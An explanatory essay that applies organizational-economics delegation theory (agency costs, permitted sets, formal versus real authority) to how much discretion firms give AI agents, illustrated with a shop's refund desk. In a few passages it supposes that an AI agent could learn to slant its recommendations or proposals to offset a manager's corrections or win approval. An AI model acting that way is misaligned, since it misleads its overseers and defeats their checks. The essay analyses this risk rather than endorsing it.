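# Delegation and authority in organizational economics as a model for AI autonomy

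## What does an organization give up when it lets someone else decide?

Organizational economics studies who makes decisions inside firms and other organizations, who checks them, and what keeps people working toward a common goal. One of its oldest subjects is delegation, which means letting someone else make a decision that one could have made oneself. The subordinate decides and acts on behalf of the principal, who may be a person or an organization. Economists usually call the subordinate an "agent", but that word now also refers to an AI agent, a system that uses tools to take many steps toward a goal somebody has given it. Companies that use AI agents have to decide how much these systems may do without asking, which looks a lot like the old question of how much a manager should leave to her staff.

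Suppose a mail-order shop has a manager whose assistant handles about 1,000 refund requests a month. She can approve each refund before it is paid. She can set limits, such as a $100 maximum, and read a sample of the decisions afterwards. Or she can let the assistant decide without limits or review. The assistant may be a new employee or an AI agent. Much of the theory applies equally to both, although they are not alike in every respect.

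### Agency costs

The assistant has read the customer's whole complaint and the manager has not, which economists call hidden information. She also cannot see whether the assistant looked at the photograph of the broken vase or just clicked "approve", which they call hidden action. *The Firm*, a unit of the CORE Econ textbook *The Economy*, describes the employment contract as incomplete. The contract leaves out how hard and how well the employee works, which the employer cares about most, because she either does not know it or could not prove it.

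This matters only when the assistant and the manager want different things. Bias is the gap between the decision the subordinate prefers and the one the principal would prefer with the same information. A human assistant may approve doubtful claims because refusals lead to unpleasant phone calls. An AI agent may do the same if its training rewarded it for pleasing customers. Adam Smith made the same complaint about company directors in 1776. He expected negligence and waste from them because they were "managers rather of other people's money than of their own".

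Jensen and Meckling (1976) opened *Theory of the Firm* with Smith's passage and then divided the problem he complained of into three costs. They argued that these costs arise whenever one party engages another to perform a service and delegates some decision-making. The principal spends money on monitoring, which includes budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as well as watching. The subordinate spends something on bonding, which means guaranteeing that he will not do certain harmful things or that he will make good the damage if he does. Some divergence between the subordinate's decisions and the principal's interests still remains, because no affordable amount of monitoring and bonding removes it. They called the money value of this divergence the residual loss.

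Some invented monthly figures for the refund desk show how the three trade off. Here, bonding means the time the assistant spends keeping a log that would expose a careless refund.

| Arrangement | Monitoring | Bonding | Loss from bad refunds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the assistant alone | $0 | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Set limits and read a sample | $600 | $200 | $900 | $1,700 |
| Approve every refund | $2,500 | $100 | $100 | $2,700 |

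Sampling, the cheapest arrangement, still lets through $900 of bad refunds. Strictly, only this $900 is residual loss in Jensen and Meckling's sense, since they measure it after the best choice of monitoring and bonding. So a bad refund in the manager's sample is not necessarily a reason to check more. Moving from sampling to full approval would save her $800 in bad refunds and $100 in bonding, but it would cost $1,900 in extra monitoring, most of it her own time.

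The manager is also a subordinate of the shop's owner, and the same kinds of costs arise when the owner delegates to her. Jensen and Meckling thought agency costs arose at every level of every organization, including universities and government bureaus. Their analysis covered only owners and top managers, because arrangements lower down are more varied and people seldom write them down in full.

### Why have a boss at all?

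It is not obvious that the shop needs an assistant who takes orders. It could buy refund decisions one at a time from an outside contractor. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why, if prices direct resources as well as economists believed, so much work happens inside firms, where a man moves from one department to another because somebody told him to. His answer was that using the market costs something. Buyers have to find out what the prices are, and they have to negotiate a contract for each exchange. Employment replaces the whole series of contracts with one, in which the worker agrees, for pay, to obey directions "within certain limits". The contract need only state the limits. (With no limits at all, Coase added in a footnote, it would be voluntary slavery.)

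The vagueness is useful because the future is uncertain. The longer a contract runs, the less able the buyer is to say in advance what she will want, while the seller may not much mind which of several things he ends up doing. Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, turned this into a model by comparing a sales contract with an employment contract. Gibbons (2004), in *Four Formal(izable) Theories of the Firm?*, gives a compact version. Write *s* for circumstances that nobody knows yet, B(*s*, *d*) for the boss's payoff from decision *d*, and W(*s*, *d*) for the worker's. Under a sales contract the two fix one decision *f* now, the one with the highest expected joint payoff. Under an employment contract the boss waits to learn *s* and then picks *b*(*s*), the decision that is best for her alone. Giving her authority is better for the pair when

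E[B(*s*, *b*(*s*)) + W(*s*, *b*(*s*))] > E[B(*s*, *f*) + W(*s*, *f*)],

where E stands for the average over the possible circumstances.

Suppose the shop has two jobs, refunds and stocktaking. On half of all mornings refunds are worth $100 to the shop and stocktaking $20, and on the other half the values are reversed. Refunds cost the assistant $10 in effort and stocktaking $30. A contract that permanently assigns him to refunds yields an average joint gain of (100 + 20)/2 − 10 = $50 a morning. If the manager chooses the job each morning, the work is always worth $100 and effort averages $20, so the joint gain is $80, and the wage can be set so that both are better off than under the fixed contract. Suppose instead that the assistant has a bad back, so stocktaking costs him $110. The manager considers only her own payoff and still orders stocktaking whenever it is worth $100. The joint gain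 falls to 100 − 60 = $40, which is $10 less than under the fixed contract.

So authority works well when it matters a lot to fit the decision to circumstances and the two sides do not disagree too much about how. If there were more than two jobs on the list, the parties could also keep the manager's authority but exclude stocktaking from it, which is the sort of limit Simon set out to derive. Gibbons points out that Simon also briefly considered delegation, in which the worker rather than the boss chooses once the circumstances are known.

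Alchian and Demsetz argued in 1972 that bosses have no special authority, because employment is voluntary exchange like any other. Raith (2023), in *Employee or Contractor?*, concedes that no court will enforce a boss's order and that the only sanction is dismissal, but argues that an employee who refuses an order, unlike a contractor who declines a job, breaks an agreement and risks losing a position worth keeping. The firm makes the position worth keeping by paying more than is needed to compensate the employee for the work, and this premium can be smaller the more often the two deal with each other. An AI agent has no wage to lose, so something else must make it follow instructions.

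Raith also doubts that authority adapts to changing needs any better than the market does. If a client needs work on the database today instead of the website, an independent IT specialist will do it, just as an employee would. But the independent specialist, unlike the employee, can say no or ask for more money. If this is right, a salary mainly buys availability at a known price, and flexibility is a smaller part of the bargain than Coase and Simon thought.

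### Cases that nobody foresaw

Oliver Williamson, the economist who did most to develop Coase's idea, emphasized conflict. When two separate firms depend on each other, each can gain by haggling over the proceeds even though the haggling produces nothing, and a common boss can end the argument with an order. The usual example is General Motors and its supplier Fisher Body. In the standard telling, their contract encouraged Fisher to put its plants where they suited Fisher but cost General Motors dearly, until General Motors bought the company. Gibbons notes that later research found facts that do not fit this story well, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as evidence for it. Williamson also argued that the choice between firm and market becomes interesting only when someone has to adapt to events that no plan covered.

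Such events make a contract incomplete, which is economists' term for an agreement that cannot cover every situation. The shop's refund policy may cover late parcels, broken goods and wrong sizes. If a supplier then announces that one batch of kettles can catch fire, the policy has no rule for that, and somebody has to decide what to do. Grossman and Hart, in a 1986 model that Gibbons summarizes, used the term "residual right of control" for the right to make any decision that the contract does not assign, and they attached that right to ownership. The right becomes more valuable as the contract leaves more decisions unassigned.

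The drawback of keeping that right is what Gibbons calls "the loss of initiative". In his example, Johnson & Johnson consists of hundreds of local operating companies, and headquarters decides which of them handles each product. Employees of the company that handles Tylenol might work hard on a version with codeine, only to hear that another company will sell it. If they expect that, they may not bother developing it.

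Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, see the same incompleteness in how developers build AI systems. A developer cannot write down a reward for every situation, just as an employer cannot cover every situation in a contract, so nobody can be sure what the finished system is optimizing. When the kettle case reaches an AI agent at the refund desk, the shop's instructions do not mention kettles, and what the agent does without instructions depends on training that nobody at the shop designed. But Hadfield and Koh also note that developers can in principle build AI agents with no dislike of work, so one of the main reasons for watching human staff would not apply to them.

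### Moving the decision or moving the knowledge

So far the manager has kept decisions because she distrusts the assistant's judgment or motives. When she does hand one over, it is because the assistant knows things she doesn't. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, start from Friedrich Hayek's argument that a central planner can never know about each half-empty freighter or idle machine. They call knowledge specific when it is hard to pass on, like the quirks of one machine or customer, and general when it is easy to pass on, like prices and quantities. A good decision needs the knowledge and the right to decide in the same place, and an organization can bring them together only by moving the knowledge to whoever has the right or moving the right to whoever has the knowledge.

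Passing on knowledge is harder than it looks in hindsight. After a mistake, it is usually clear that one fact would have prevented it and would have taken a minute to pass on. But the person who held the fact did not know beforehand that it would matter, and to be safe would have had to pass on everything of that kind, most of it useless. When the manager writes instructions for an assistant, human or AI, it may not occur to her to mention that a certain customer is about to place a large order and that the shop should not quarrel with that customer over $40.

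The chapter's central diagram shows how an organization's losses change as a single decision moves down the hierarchy, away from the chief executive. Losses from poor information fall at first, since people further down know more about the case. Losses from inconsistent objectives rise at an increasing rate. The best place for the decision is the level where moving it one more step down would add as much loss from inconsistent objectives as it would remove from poor information. Even there, the organization will make some bad decisions out of ignorance and some out of conflicting interests.

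It is also unclear whether better information technology centralizes decisions or decentralizes them. Mrs. Fields' Cookies used computers to send detailed store data to headquarters, which could then direct its shops almost hour by hour. J.C. Penney used satellite television to show goods to its store managers, who could then do much of the buying themselves because they knew local tastes. In each case, the people who received the information could make more of the decisions. An AI agent at the refund desk could have either effect. It could summarize a thousand complaints so the manager can decide, or it could use the shop's policies and her notes to decide on the spot.

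### Competence, discretion and formal authority

People often confuse three things when they discuss how much to trust an assistant. Competence is how well the assistant decides. Discretion is the range of choices it may make without asking. Formal authority is the recognized right to decide, including the right to overrule.

They come apart all the time. A trainee doctor may diagnose better than her supervisor and still need a signature, and a mediocre cashier may have a free hand with refunds under $50 because nobody wants to be called over for $50. In a corporation, as Jensen and Meckling's 1992 chapter describes it, all decision rights belong in principle to the board and the chief executive, who parcel them out by rules and can change the rules. A machine operator may run the machine but may not sell it and keep the money, and he may not sell his right to run it either. What he has is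 discretion on loan. (Whether the person who holds formal authority has much real authority, meaning effective control over what happens, is a further question.)

The distinction matters for AI because a more competent model does not automatically get more discretion. If a shop upgrades the model that handles its refunds, the new model has the same discretion as the old one until someone at the shop changes the settings.

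### Four grades of AI autonomy

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into four steps, which give a convenient scale for AI autonomy. Someone proposes an action (initiation), someone approves it (ratification), someone carries it out (implementation), and someone measures the result and hands out rewards (monitoring). An organization can assign each step separately.

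| Grade | Proposes | Approves | Carries out | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | AI | Person | Person | Person |
| Approval of each action | AI | Person | AI | Person |
| Action under monitoring | AI | AI, within limits | AI | Person |
| Action without review | AI | AI | AI | Nobody |

A shop can give an AI agent four grades of discretion over refunds. At the first, the agent drafts a recommendation and the manager issues the refund herself. At the second, it prepares the payment and waits for her approval. At the third, it pays, and she reviews a sample and can reverse payments she disagrees with, at some cost. At the fourth, it pays and nobody checks. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on a similar distinction between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The agent's discretion grows with each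 grade, but the shop keeps formal authority throughout because it can always switch the system off.

Requiring a person's approval does not always make decisions safer. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which the right answer is known and each decider in a chain may correct earlier errors or add new ones. The best order depends on each decider's chance of correcting an error divided by their chance of introducing one, and whoever has the highest ratio should go last. A manager who corrects 60 percent of errors but spoils 2 percent of good decisions has a ratio of 30. An AI agent that corrects 80 percent and spoils 1 percent has a ratio of 80, so it should decide after her. In 2025, Hadfield and Koh thought the final decider would probably still be human, but they didn't think this was inevitable.

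Fama and Jensen would have found the fourth grade strange for any important decision. They hypothesized that when the people who propose and carry out decisions bear little of the financial result, organizations that survive give approval and monitoring to somebody else. One person can safely do all four steps if she bears the losses from her mistakes, as the owner of a small shop does. An AI agent doesn't bear those losses, so the fourth grade suits only decisions where little is at stake. For example, if unchecked refunds lose the shop $500 a month and the cheapest useful sample costs $600 to read, the manager should let the assistant issue refunds without review.

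## When is it better to let a well-informed but biased subordinate decide?

In 1977, Bengt Holmström posed the problem of which decisions a principal should permit when her subordinate knows more than she does but is biased. He returned to it in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). The principal cannot pay the subordinate more for choosing one thing rather than another, but she can fix a set of permitted decisions in advance and let him pick the one he likes best. The $100 maximum at the refund desk is a simple answer to this problem.

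Many firms handle investment this way. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) describes companies where division managers decide on projects up to a certain size and their superiors decide on larger ones. In other companies, division managers decide on projects that affect daily operations but not on those that affect the future of the whole firm. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) lists tariff caps, fiscal rules and regulation among the model's other uses.

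Ruling out payments is a strong assumption for employees, who can earn bonuses, but it suits AI agents. A shop cannot offer an AI agent $5 for each refund it gets right. Once the developer has trained the model, the shop can influence its decisions mostly through instructions and permissions.

### The refund desk in numbers

Suppose everything in the shop costs $100. The right refund is a share θ of the price, and every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The assistant sees θ and the manager does not. If the shop refunds a share *y*, the manager's loss is (*y* − θ)² and the assistant's is (*y* − θ − *b*)², so his ideal refund is always *b* higher than hers. (He can add store credit, so a refund may exceed the price.) Squaring makes a $20 error four times as bad as a $10 error. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) uses the same setup, which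 is the standard test case in this literature.

If the manager decides alone, her best option is to pay everyone half the price. Her average loss is then the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. The square root of that loss corresponds to a typical error of $29.

If she lets the assistant decide without limits, he always pays θ + *b*, so her loss is *b*². With a bias of $10 (*b* = 0.1), the loss is 0.010.

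She can also let him pay anything up to a cap of 1 − *b*. He then pays θ + *b* to customers who are due less than 1 − 2*b*, and the cap to everyone else. Her average loss is

*b*²(1 − 2*b*) + ∫ (1 − *b* − θ)² dθ, with the integral running from 1 − 2*b* to 1,

which comes to *b*² − 2*b*³ + (2/3)*b*³ = *b*² − (4/3)*b*³. At *b* = 0.1 the cap is $90 and the loss is 0.0087. Customers who are due between $80 and $100 all get $90, which is too much for some and too little for others but right on average. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give the general rule for placing the cap. It should be the decision the principal would make herself if all she knew was that the case was one where the cap binds.

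Goltsman and colleagues proved that no other binding rule does better in this example, even one that uses lotteries. The formula for the cap holds for *b* up to 1/2. Above that, the assistant's information is no use to the manager, and she should pay everyone half the price.

### Why not just ask for advice?

If the manager keeps the decision and asks her assistant what each customer is due, he will exaggerate, she will discount what he tells her, and he will exaggerate more to make up for it. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that when statements carry no penalty and bind nobody, a biased adviser can credibly report only a range that contains the truth.

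With a $10 bias, a single report can separate only two ranges, "less than $30" and "more than $30". The manager pays the average of the reported range, $15 or $65. For a customer who is due exactly $30, the assistant would like to pay $40. Both payments are $25 away from that, so he has no reason to lie. If the manager drew the line at $50 instead, she would pay $25 or $75, and the assistant would report the upper range for a customer who is due $45. The upper range has to be wider because large claims are less credible from someone who always wants to pay more.

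Her average loss with advice is 0.031, about three times the loss from full delegation. Goltsman and colleagues show that even with a neutral mediator or several rounds of talk, the loss cannot fall below *b*(1 − *b*)/3. That is 0.030 here, so more conversation would hardly help.

| Arrangement | Loss with a $10 bias | Loss with a $30 bias |
|---|---|---|
| Manager decides alone | 0.083 | 0.083 |
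| Manager decides after one report | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Assistant decides, no limit | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Assistant decides, best cap | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

With a $10 bias, full delegation brings nearly all the benefit of delegation with a cap. With a $30 bias, full delegation is worse than deciding alone, but delegation with a $70 cap is considerably better. So a manager who considers only keeping a decision or delegating it fully will sometimes keep decisions that she should delegate with a cap.

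*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares advice with full delegation in general, and finds that the principal does better to delegate as long as the conflict is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In the refund example, a single report is informative only if the bias is below $25, and full delegation gives her a smaller expected loss over that whole range. Delegation remains better than deciding alone up to a bias of about $29, where *b*² reaches 1/12.

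Whether the manager should delegate depends on how large the assistant's bias is relative to her own uncertainty. Suppose that for one product the right refund always lies between $40 and $60. The manager can pay $50 without looking at the case and have a typical error of under $6, so letting an assistant with a $10 bias decide would make refunds less accurate. She should still let that assistant decide on products where her own typical error would be larger than the assistant's bias.

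Dessein also found cases where the principal should hand the decision to an intermediary. With the numbers above, if the assistant has a $30 bias, the manager could put a supervisor with a $15 bias in charge and let the assistant advise the supervisor. Their biases are close enough for the advice to be useful, and the manager's loss falls to 0.066. This is better than deciding alone but no better than the $70 cap.

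A more obvious compromise is to delegate but keep a veto. Dessein found that this typically leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The reason, as Alonso and Matouschek point out, is that a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him acts strategically, so his knowledge is wasted. If the manager rejects large refunds because she suspects the assistant is too generous, the assistant may propose a smaller one even for a customer who is due $85. This counts against requiring approval of each action, but only when the approver has nothing to go on except the proposal. It doesn't apply to a manager who opens the file and looks at the photograph of the broken vase.

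It is unclear how far this applies to advice from an AI agent. A biased subordinate's advice is hard to use because he adjusts it to how the manager will respond. If an AI agent always recommended exactly $10 too much, even after the manager began subtracting $10, its advice would be as useful as an unbiased adviser's, and she would have no reason to delegate except to save time. But if its developer kept training it on whether customers ended up happy, it might learn to recommend $20 too much to offset her correction.

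### How competent does the subordinate have to be?

So far the assistant has known exactly what each customer is due. Suppose instead that he makes the best possible estimate, and that the variance of the remaining error is *s*². With full delegation he pays his estimate plus *b*. His errors are as often too high as too low, so they do not interact with the bias, and the manager's loss is *s*² + *b*². Full delegation beats deciding alone when

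*s*² + *b*² < 1/12.

| Assistant's typical error | Error variance *s*² | Largest bias worth tolerating |
|---|---|---|
| $28 | 0.08 | $6 |
| $24 | 0.06 | $15 |
| $20 | 0.04 | $21 |
| $14 | 0.02 | $25 |
| $0 | 0 | $29 |

A more competent assistant can therefore have more bias and still be worth delegating to, but further gains in competence raise the tolerable bias by less and less. Cutting the error from $28 to $24 raises it by $9, while cutting the error from $14 to zero raises it by only $4. No degree of competence justifies unlimited discretion for an assistant whose bias is above $29.

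The manager's competence matters just as much. If she can estimate refunds with an error variance of 0.03 (a typical error of $17), that figure replaces 1/12 in the condition, and she should not tolerate a bias of more than $17 even from a perfectly informed assistant. This suggests that AI agents will get discretion soonest where they know much more than the people they work for, rather than simply where they perform best.

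*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) shows that a principal may prefer a less expert subordinate to a more expert one with the same bias. Anesi and Seidmann credit Ivanov with finding such cases in Holmström's model in 2010. For example, an assistant with the same $10 bias as before might know only which quarter of the range the right refund lies in. The manager permits four amounts: $12.50, $37.50, $62.50 and $87.50. For a customer in the lowest quarter, the assistant would like to pay $22.50. That is closer to $12.50 than to $37.50, so he pays $12.50, as the manager would have. The same happens in the other quarters. The manager's loss is 0.0052, compared with 0.0087 when she sets the best cap for a perfectly informed assistant.

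This works because an assistant with coarse knowledge cannot be slightly too generous, so he must be either $25 too generous or not too generous at all. With no limits on this assistant, her loss would be 0.015, so she gains from his ignorance only if she matches the permitted amounts to what he knows. Restricting what a person notices would be hard, but it might be easier with an AI agent because the shop controls which data the agent can see.

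### When a simple cap is not the best limit

Caps are easy to explain and enforce, but they are not always best. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that the best permitted set is an interval, meaning a range with no gaps, when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

What counts as sufficient depends on how common the different cases are. For a constant bias, Ball and Gao give a condition that is enough to guarantee an interval. If *f*(θ) is the density of cases at θ, then

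*f*′(θ)/*f*(θ) > −1/*b* for every θ.

The condition means that large claims must not become rare too quickly. With a $10 bias, it fails if the frequency of claims falls by more than about 63 percent for each extra $10 due. With a $30 bias, it fails even if that fall is spread over $30.

To see why, suppose the manager forbids refunds between $40 and $60. An assistant who wanted to pay $45 now pays $40, which is usually closer to what the manager wants. An assistant who wanted to pay $55 now pays $60, which is worse for the manager. If the two kinds of claim are about equally common, the manager loses on balance and should allow refunds in that range. If the smaller claims are far more common, she gains and should keep the ban.

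Gaps in the permitted set also help when the subordinate is too inclined to compromise. Anesi and Seidmann give the example of a jury that is unsure about a murder charge and would like to settle on manslaughter. Courts instruct jurors to convict on the lesser charge only if they agree that the defendant committed it. This rules out the compromise, so jurors who doubt the murder charge have to acquit. Amador and colleagues mention hospitals that let volunteers choose only from fixed shifts. They also give conditions under which a short menu, or a menu combined with a range, is better than any single interval.

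All these results assume that the principal knows how common each kind of case is. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) drops that assumption. The best rule then has a default action and a range of discretion above it, with a gap between them, so the subordinate gets discretion only when there is a strong case for leaving the default. The rule also involves chance, which doesn't help in the refund example. A shop that has just put an AI agent on a new product line, with no record of past claims, is in roughly this position. It could make "no refund" the default and allow only refunds of $30 or more, so that the agent needs a good reason to pay anything.

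### Does a better-aligned subordinate get more discretion?

In the refund example, the best cap is 1 − *b*, so it rises from $70 to $90 as the subordinate's bias falls from $30 to $10. Political scientists call the idea that a less biased subordinate should get more discretion the ally principle. Hu and Lei (2022) note in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* that Holmström showed the principle holds under general conditions as long as the principal uses only interval limits, and that Alonso and Matouschek's 2008 paper shows how it can fail when the best permitted set has gaps.

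It also fails when there are only a few possible circumstances. Anesi and Seidmann find that a slightly larger bias then usually moves all the permitted decisions upward without changing how many there are. For example, a shop with five standard grades of damage might respond to a more generous assistant by changing the five permitted amounts without removing any.

*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) studies a proposer who needs another person's consent and offers that person a menu of options. The closer their preferences are, the less the proposer fears a veto, and the shorter the menu gets. The proposer grants discretion here as a concession to someone who might refuse. An AI agent at a refund desk usually cannot block the shop's plans, so the ally principle is the better guide there, though it would be a worse guide for a regulator or business partner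 whose consent the shop needs.

Ball and Gao find another exception. When the subordinate has to work to become informed, a small bias can be better than none.

### Permission rules as permitted sets

People who deploy AI agents usually write permissions as a list. At the refund desk, the agent may read the order history, issue refunds up to $90 and send a replacement, but it may not change prices or close accounts. Such a list is a permitted set in Holmström's sense, although most of the items are separate actions rather than amounts. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2022) likewise models delegation as a menu of actions from which the informed party chooses.

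In some respects Holmström's model fits software better than it fits people. In the model, the principal must keep to the set of decisions she said she would allow. A human boss can always go back on her word, though repeated dealings may give her reason not to, whereas a spending limit in software stays in place until somebody changes it.

The model also implies that the manager should not judge each permission on its own, because the effect of removing one depends on what the agent will do instead. Suppose she forbids partial refunds because the agent tends to offer them too readily. If full refunds are still allowed, the agent may issue those, which would be worse. Adding a harmless-looking option can also cost her money if the agent picks it over one she liked better. She would need to look at what the agent chooses from the whole list, not just check the list for dangerous items.

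Many permission systems also have a third category, actions that the agent may take only after asking. This is a veto in the model, so Dessein's doubts about vetoes apply. They matter less if the AI agent does not slant its proposals to get them approved, but an agent that learned from past approvals and rejections might well slant them.

### When nobody knows the bias

Every calculation so far has assumed that the manager knows *b*. She might know it after working with an assistant for ten years. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) objects that this assumption is unrealistic for AI systems, and treats both the system's values and its competence as uncertain.

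When the bias is uncertain, the loss from full delegation in the refund example becomes *s*² plus the average of *b*², which is larger than the square of the average bias. Suppose an AI agent is perfectly informed but equally likely to be $30 too generous or $30 too stingy. Its average bias is zero, but the loss is still 0.090, which is more than the manager's loss from deciding alone. A cap would address only the excess generosity.

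Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the point with a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she decides alone she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob knows more, because he can rule out one of the two wrong values. But he values whatever is in the box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, and she doesn't know which. Without that bias, he would earn her 2.33. With it he earns her 1.92, so she should decide for herself. (The paper's own score makes Bob look much worse than this, because the sum leaves out two of the cases in which he opened a winning box.)

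We can also use the example to test whether competence makes up for a bias that nobody knows. Suppose Bob could look into the box himself. If he overvalued it by 4, he would still leave −5 alone. If he undervalued it by 3, he would still take the 8, but the 3 would be worth nothing to him, so he might or might not take it. Alice would get at least 3.17 on average. The competence result therefore holds even when the bias is uncertain, at least for a decision like this one, where the outcomes are far apart and the possible biases are too small to change Bob's mind about most of them.

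The case for delegating to a well-informed but biased subordinate does not justify letting an AI system decide everything. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal should delegate every possible problem only under very demanding conditions. If she and the system share the same values, she must totally trust its beliefs, meaning that whenever she learns that it expects a quantity to be at least some amount, she must come to expect at least that amount too. If their values may differ, learning what the system believes and wants must lead her to agree with its ranking of any two actions, unless she is indifferent between them. Otherwise, they will rank some pair of actions differently, and delegating a choice between just those two would go wrong from her point of view.

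This test is strict, since a single bad problem, however unlikely, is enough to fail it. Hardly any human employee would pass. The other test is more useful for a shop. A system passes if delegating to it does better on average over the problems that are likely to come up, so even a system with a substantial bias can pass.

The answer then depends on which problems come up, and a more capable system may change which ones do. Herrmann and colleagues call the range of problems and options open to a system its reach. In their example, Alice can open three boxes and Bob can open those three plus two more. They have the same beliefs and values, but Bob's average box is worth 1.90 and Alice's 0.67. The two extra boxes contain no losses, so greater reach was bound to help here. Herrmann and colleagues accept that greater reach can also make things much worse if it brings worse options.

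Suppose the shop upgrades its AI agent, and the new one saves $500 a month on refunds because it makes fewer mistakes. The manager also lets it negotiate with suppliers, which the old agent wasn't good enough to do. If there is a 1 percent chance each month that it signs a contract that costs the shop $80,000, the expected loss is $800 a month, which is $300 more than the agent saves on refunds. Unless its other contracts bring in more than $300 a month, the shop was better off with the old agent, even though the new one is better at every task. This can happen even if the new agent has the same bias as the old one, because it now makes decisions where that bias costs the shop more.

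The manager can use the new agent's competence while limiting what it may decide. She can let it handle refunds but not suppliers. She can also learn about its bias on refunds by watching a few hundred of them, since each mistake costs little. Herrmann and colleagues suggest this kind of trial and error for repeated, low-stakes decisions, but they warn that it is less useful as the stakes rise. She may learn little from refunds about what the agent would sign with a supplier, and a few bad contracts could put the shop out of business before she found out.

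## Does the person with the right to decide really decide?

In Holmström's delegation problem, the assistant already knows what each customer is due. Often, though, nobody knows the answer until somebody does a good deal of work to find it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, asked who ends up deciding in that situation. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may simply follow the top executives, who often approve whatever the divisions send them.

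The boss in such a chain can reverse any decision. But if she knows much less than her subordinate, and their interests don't clash much, overruling him would probably make things worse. So she approves whatever he proposes, which Aghion and Tirole call rubber-stamping.

### Two people look for a good project

Suppose the mail-order shop wants to add a new product line, and the manager and her assistant both look for a supplier. At first all the suppliers look alike, but some would be disastrous, so neither person would pick one at random.

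The manager would earn *B* from her favorite supplier, once she knows which it is. The assistant's favorite would give him a private benefit *b*, such as less paperwork or a good line on his CV. (Earlier, *b* stood for bias.) If the shop chooses his favorite, she can expect only α*B*, where α is the congruence between them and lies between 0 and 1. Likewise, if it chooses hers, he can expect β*b*. In the simplest case, only two suppliers are any good, each person gains from just one of them, and α and β both equal the chance that both people gain from the same one.

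The manager learns everything about the suppliers with probability *E* and otherwise learns nothing. The assistant does so with probability *e*. Raising these probabilities takes effort, which costs her *C*(*E*) and him *c*(*e*). If the manager has formal authority and knows the answer, she picks her own favorite. If only the assistant knows, he recommends his favorite and she accepts, because α*B* is better than nothing. If neither knows, the shop adds no product line. Their payoffs are

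manager: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *C*(*E*)

assistant: *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *c*(*e*).

If she gives him formal authority, he picks his own favorite whenever he knows the answer, and takes her suggestion only when he doesn't. The payoffs become

manager: *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB* − *C*(*E*)

assistant: *eb* + (1 − *e*)*E*β*b* − *c*(*e*).

Each of them works until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in. With *C*′ and *c*′ for the cost of that last bit of effort, this gives

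manager has the right: (1 − α*e*)*B* = *C*′(*E*) and (1 − *E*)*b* = *c*′(*e*)

assistant has the right: (1 − *e*)*B* = *C*′(*E*) and (1 − β*E*)*b* = *c*′(*e*).

Of these conditions, those on the assistant's side matter most. When the manager has the right to decide, the assistant's search is wasted whenever she finds the answer herself, so the harder she searches, the less he searches. In ordinary supervision, by contrast, closer checking improves behavior if everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement. The model therefore fits the choice of a supplier better than routine refunds.

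### How often the subordinate gets his way

Let both payoffs be 1, let α and β be 0.5, and let the cost of effort be *E*² for the manager and *e*² for the assistant. If the manager has formal authority, their effort choices satisfy 1 − *e*/2 = 2*E* and 1 − *E* = 2*e*, so *E* = 3/7 and *e* = 2/7. She finds the answer herself in 21 of 49 cases. The assistant's recommendation prevails in (4/7) × (2/7), or 8 of 49, and nothing happens in the other 20. He therefore decides 8 of every 29 projects that go ahead, or about 28 percent, although she could have overruled him every time.

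Now suppose the manager is also moving the warehouse, and her effort costs twice as much.

| Arrangement | *E* | *e* | Assistant's choice prevails | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager has the right | 0.43 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.327 |
| The same, with her effort twice as costly | 0.20 | 0.40 | 62% | 0.280 |
| Assistant has the right | 0.29 | 0.43 | 72% | 0.296 |

Doubling her cost moves most of the real authority to the assistant, while formal authority stays where it was. Her payoff would have fallen to 0.235 if he had gone on working as before, but his extra initiative makes up about half of that loss.

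Giving the assistant the right to decide raises his effort even more, but she loses control over which supplier the shop picks. With these numbers, she should keep the right. If α and β were both 0.8, she would get 0.398 by giving it away and 0.391 by keeping it. Giving it away becomes the better choice once their congruence is above about 0.70. She should also keep decisions she already understands well. If her own chance of knowing the answer is above α, she would rather have an ignorant assistant who follows her suggestion than an informed one who is free to ignore it. Aghion and Tirole thought this was why companies keep control of their core businesses.

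They gave one other reason to hand over formal authority: people value it. An employee may care a great deal about choosing his own clothes while his boss hardly cares. If she leaves the choice to him, he will accept a lower wage or give way on something else.

### Busy bosses and urgent decisions

Giving a manager more subordinates, or a wider span of control, has the same effect as raising her cost of effort. If her cost depends on the total effort she spreads over her assistants, a second assistant changes her condition to 1 − *e*/2 = 4*E*. This is the same condition as in the warehouse case, so each assistant's choice prevails 62 percent of the time. With ten assistants, the figure is 92 percent.

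Aghion and Tirole concluded that a firm should deliberately overload its managers a little. A manager is overloaded when adding another subordinate would lose the firm money if everyone kept working as before. The firm gains anyway, because the other subordinates show more initiative when their boss has less time to interfere. A boss could instead promise to spend less time supervising, but nobody would believe her, whereas an overloaded boss doesn't have the time to interfere.

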